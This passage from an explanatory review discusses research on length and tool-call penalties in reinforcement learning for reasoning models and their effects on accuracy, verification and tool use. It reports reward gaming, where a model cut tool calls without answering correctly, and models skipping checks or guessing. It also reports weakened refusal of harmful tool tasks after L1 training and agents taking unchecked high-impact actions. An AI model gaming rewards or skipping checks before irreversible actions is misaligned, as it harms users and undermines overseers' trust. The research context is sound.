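α cancels out, so a tiny penalty favours short answers as strongly as a large one does. When Arora and Zanette tried this division, answers quickly got shorter and accuracy fell sharply, so they left the division out of their method.

### Easy and hard problems

How many tokens the penalty saves depends heavily on how much reasoning a problem needs. Arora and Zanette trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). Compared with the same training without a penalty, a penalty of α = 0.2 reduced token use by 77% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but by only 22% on AIME 2024, a difficult US competition. Compared with the original model, α = 0.1 shortened answers on MATH, a set of intermediate difficulty, from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by 1%. On AIME, α = 0.2 shortened them from about 14,000 to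 9,000 and lowered accuracy by 2%. Accuracy dropped further at α = 0.4, probably because the answers shortened too fast for the model to adapt.

*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model could lose 90% of its reasoning on GSM8K and still answer correctly. Models can cut less of their reasoning on harder problems. *LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) penalised only the part of an answer beyond a target length, and adjusted the penalty during training until the average length approached the target. The table gives the LEASH results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four maths competitions, ordered from easiest to hardest for the model.

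| Competition | Original model | Target of 12,000 tokens | Target of 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 93.8% (12,961 tokens) | 93.3% (8,873) | 91.1% (7,277) |
| AIME 2024 | 80.8% (19,193) | 79.7% (14,211) | 76.6% (12,086) |
| AIME 2025 | 74.6% (21,414) | 73.3% (16,700) | 66.5% (14,135) |
| HMMT 2025 | 52.9% (24,645) | 51.9% (17,926) | 46.0% (14,671) |

The looser target cut about a quarter of the tokens and lowered accuracy by about 1 point on average. The tighter target lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, with the largest losses on the two hardest competitions. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning where the original answers averaged only 4,742 tokens, the tighter target barely changed accuracy.

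These comparisons mix the effect of the penalty with that of extra training. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, separated the two by training models in the same way with penalties of different strengths, including none. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length, in both maths and programming. On AIME 2024, one 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% when trained with a penalty, with answers of about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5% when trained without one, with answers of over 12,000 tokens. For a smaller model, however, the version without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised version.

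Longer reasoning had a benefit that these scores don't show. When Nohara and colleagues asked each question many times, the most common answer was right more often as reasoning grew longer, even where single answers became less accurate on average, because the other answers scattered more widely. A moderate penalty can therefore make a single attempt more reliable, but a weaker penalty may work better for someone who can run many attempts and take the most common answer.

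### Shorter reasoning without lost accuracy

Several studies found little or no loss of accuracy. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a discount factor below 1 for each reasoning token. On GSM8K, this shortened a Qwen model's answers from 218 tokens to 170, with accuracy unchanged at 91.1%. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, used 37% fewer tokens on AIME 2025, and its accuracy rose from 14.0% to 19.3%. On another set of competition problems, its accuracy fell by about 1 point.

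The researchers tried several discount factors and reported the one that gave the shortest answers without lowering accuracy in training, so the result shows only that a harmless discount exists. In a separate test, stronger discounting reduced accuracy. Discounting the whole response instead of just the reasoning also lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 point, partly because the model sometimes dropped zeros from the ends of long numbers.

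Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that earlier models lost accuracy because of poor training methods. They used one of the simplest penalties, cutting off answers that ran too long, but improved the learning algorithm. Their models wrote over 70% less and were more accurate than earlier baselines. Outside maths, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reports that a length penalty improved accuracy and efficiency when a model judged whether stories contained plot holes.

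### Checks and guesses

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model checks its work. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow a token budget in the prompt. The reward for the version called L1-Exact is

r = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 · |n − L|

where n is the budget and L the length of the answer. Missing the budget by 1,000 tokens in either direction loses 0.3. A second version, L1-Max, treats the budget as an upper limit and favours shorter correct answers. Words associated with self-correction and verification made up about twice as large a share of the text at 4,096 tokens as at 512. Since the longer text also has eight times as many tokens, it contained about 16 times as many of these words. Accuracy rose with length too, roughly in proportion to its logarithm, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that came from checking.

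Li and colleagues also found that the model reflected less after training with their penalty. Redundant phrases such as "rethink" became much rarer, while the model kept its essential planning and summarising. Whether the reduction matters depends on when the model checks its work. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) counted words related to checking before and after the answer first appeared in the text. Ordinary training for accuracy increased both counts. Checks before that point may lead the model to the right answer, and checks after the right answer has appeared are often redundant, but a plain length penalty applies equally to both.

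A fixed length penalty also treats an efficient answer and a lucky guess of equal length the same. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that suggests search queries, warns that a short response may mean that the user's intent was obvious or that the model guessed a popular query without using the input. Under a fixed penalty, the model briefly gave direct predictions with little visible reasoning. As the penalty continued, the reasoning disappeared before the model had learned to base its suggestions on the input.

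Unanswerable questions measure guessing more directly. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared L1 models with the models they came from. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model recognised 51.0% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 34.6% for L1-Exact and 36.6% for L1-Max. Instructing the original model to be concise lowered its rate only to 48.8%. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, both L1 versions recognised unanswerable questions slightly more often than the original.

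### When skipping a check pays

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.02 for each tool call it saves. It has finished a task and can make one more call to check the result. The check has a 5% chance of catching an error, and an uncaught error reduces the reward by 1, so checking is worth 0.05 on average. Skipping the check earns only 0.02, so it lowers the expected return by 0.03. The agent would have an incentive to skip the check only if the reward for saving a call were more than 0.05.

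A second check might catch a further error only 1% of the time, which makes it worth 0.01. With a penalty of 0.02 per call, the agent should make the first check and skip the second. A small penalty can therefore remove redundant checks while keeping useful ones.

The calculation goes wrong if the reward understates how bad an error is. Many training rewards give 1 for a correct result and 0 for any other, so a misspelt name counts the same as a deleted database. Suppose a check before a deletion carries a penalty of 0.02 and catches an error 1% of the time, and the error should count as a loss of 100. The check prevents an average loss of 1, fifty times its penalty, but a reward that counts the error as a loss of 1 values the check at only 0.01 and favours skipping it. An agent can also learn to skip checks because errors were rare in its training tasks, and it would then miss many errors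 if they became common in use.

### A cost for each tool call

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, reward a model for answering correctly with few tool calls. In one version of their method, a correct answer after m calls earns

r = cos(πm/(2m + c))

and a wrong answer earns 0. The constant c is the maximum number of calls, which was 4 in their search experiments. A correct answer then earns 1 without a search, 0.87 after one search, 0.71 after two and 0.50 after four.

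This penalty is much larger than 0.02 per call. A model with a 90% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.90 if it answers at once. If it searches first, it gets at most 0.87, even if the search makes the answer certain. The reward therefore favours answering without searching when the model is already more than 87% likely to be right.

Wang and colleagues multiply the reward for correctness by the reward for making few tool calls because, when they added the two instead, the model raised its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly. This resembles the driving rewards under which a car could score well without completing its trip.

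The table compares models trained with and without the tool term. Natural Questions and HotpotQA are sets of factual questions that the models answered with a search engine. On AIME, the tool ran code.

| Model size and task | Accuracy without the term | Accuracy with it | Average calls without | Average calls with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, Natural Questions | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
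| 3 billion, HotpotQA | 27.9% | 26.0% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 7 billion, Natural Questions | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 7 billion, HotpotQA | 38.0% | 38.3% | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 7 billion, AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion, AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 2.1 | 0.8 |

The larger model made far fewer searches with almost no change in accuracy, while the smaller one lost up to 5 points. On AIME 2025, the difference is one question out of 30. The table's results for the search tasks come from training with PPO. With GRPO and a slightly different reward term for tool use, accuracy on these tasks rose in all four comparisons, by 2.5 to 5.3 points. One possible reason is that needless calls can add irrelevant material that derails the reasoning. In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) observe this in models that work with images.

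The search comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to search only when necessary. They didn't change the prompt in the code experiments. Although overall accuracy was stable, some individual answers changed. On Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter model newly got 6.5% of questions right and newly got 6.9% wrong. Some of this change would probably occur between any two training runs. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many of the searches the model no longer made were checks.

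The GRPO version scores each attempt against the fewest calls that any correct attempt at the same question has used so far. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates the ideal number of calls in the same way, but keeps the scores for accuracy and tool use separate. With this kind of estimate, one lucky guess without a search can lower the target to zero calls, so later attempts that look up the answer earn less reward.

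Other designs from 2026 leave room for checks. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalises only calls beyond a budget B:

penalty = α · max(0, calls − B)/B

The budget is based on the number of calls in a reference solution, with an adjustable allowance added so that an agent can make a few checks without penalty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) similarly weakens its length penalty for correct answers to problems that the model rarely solves.

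### Harmful actions

The searches and calculations in these experiments change nothing outside the model, so skipping one can lead to a wrong answer but not to a deleted file. In the closest test of harmful actions, Zeng and colleagues gave models tools and asked them to carry out harmful tasks. The original 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had a completion rate of 55.5%, compared with 61.7% for L1-Exact and 61.3% for L1-Max. On a separate set of harmful requests without tools, the share of safe responses fell from 68.8% to about 58%.

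The length term may not have caused this change, because the L1 models also had extra training, and Zeng and colleagues had no version with the same training but no length term. Shorter reasoning also doesn't always have this effect. An instruction to be concise lowered the completion rate to 52.0%, and a method that trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, chosen with safety in mind, left it at 55.4%. The test also measures whether a model obeys a malicious user, not whether it acts without permission to save a step.

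None of these studies isolates the effect of an efficiency reward on harmful or unauthorised actions, and neither do reports of overeager agents. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), some agents under pressure to meet a deadline or complete a task took high-impact actions without adequate checks, but the pressure came from the test scenario, not a training reward. *LiveClawBench* (2026) found that agents often caused harm by doing too much, such as gathering private information from several services or changing files unnecessarily. A penalty for each tool call might discourage some of that behaviour, though it might also discourage checks.

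Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of an agent that differ only in the penalty per tool call, on tasks where a quick check reveals whether an irreversible action is safe. They could then count how often each copy skips the check and how often it does damage as a result.
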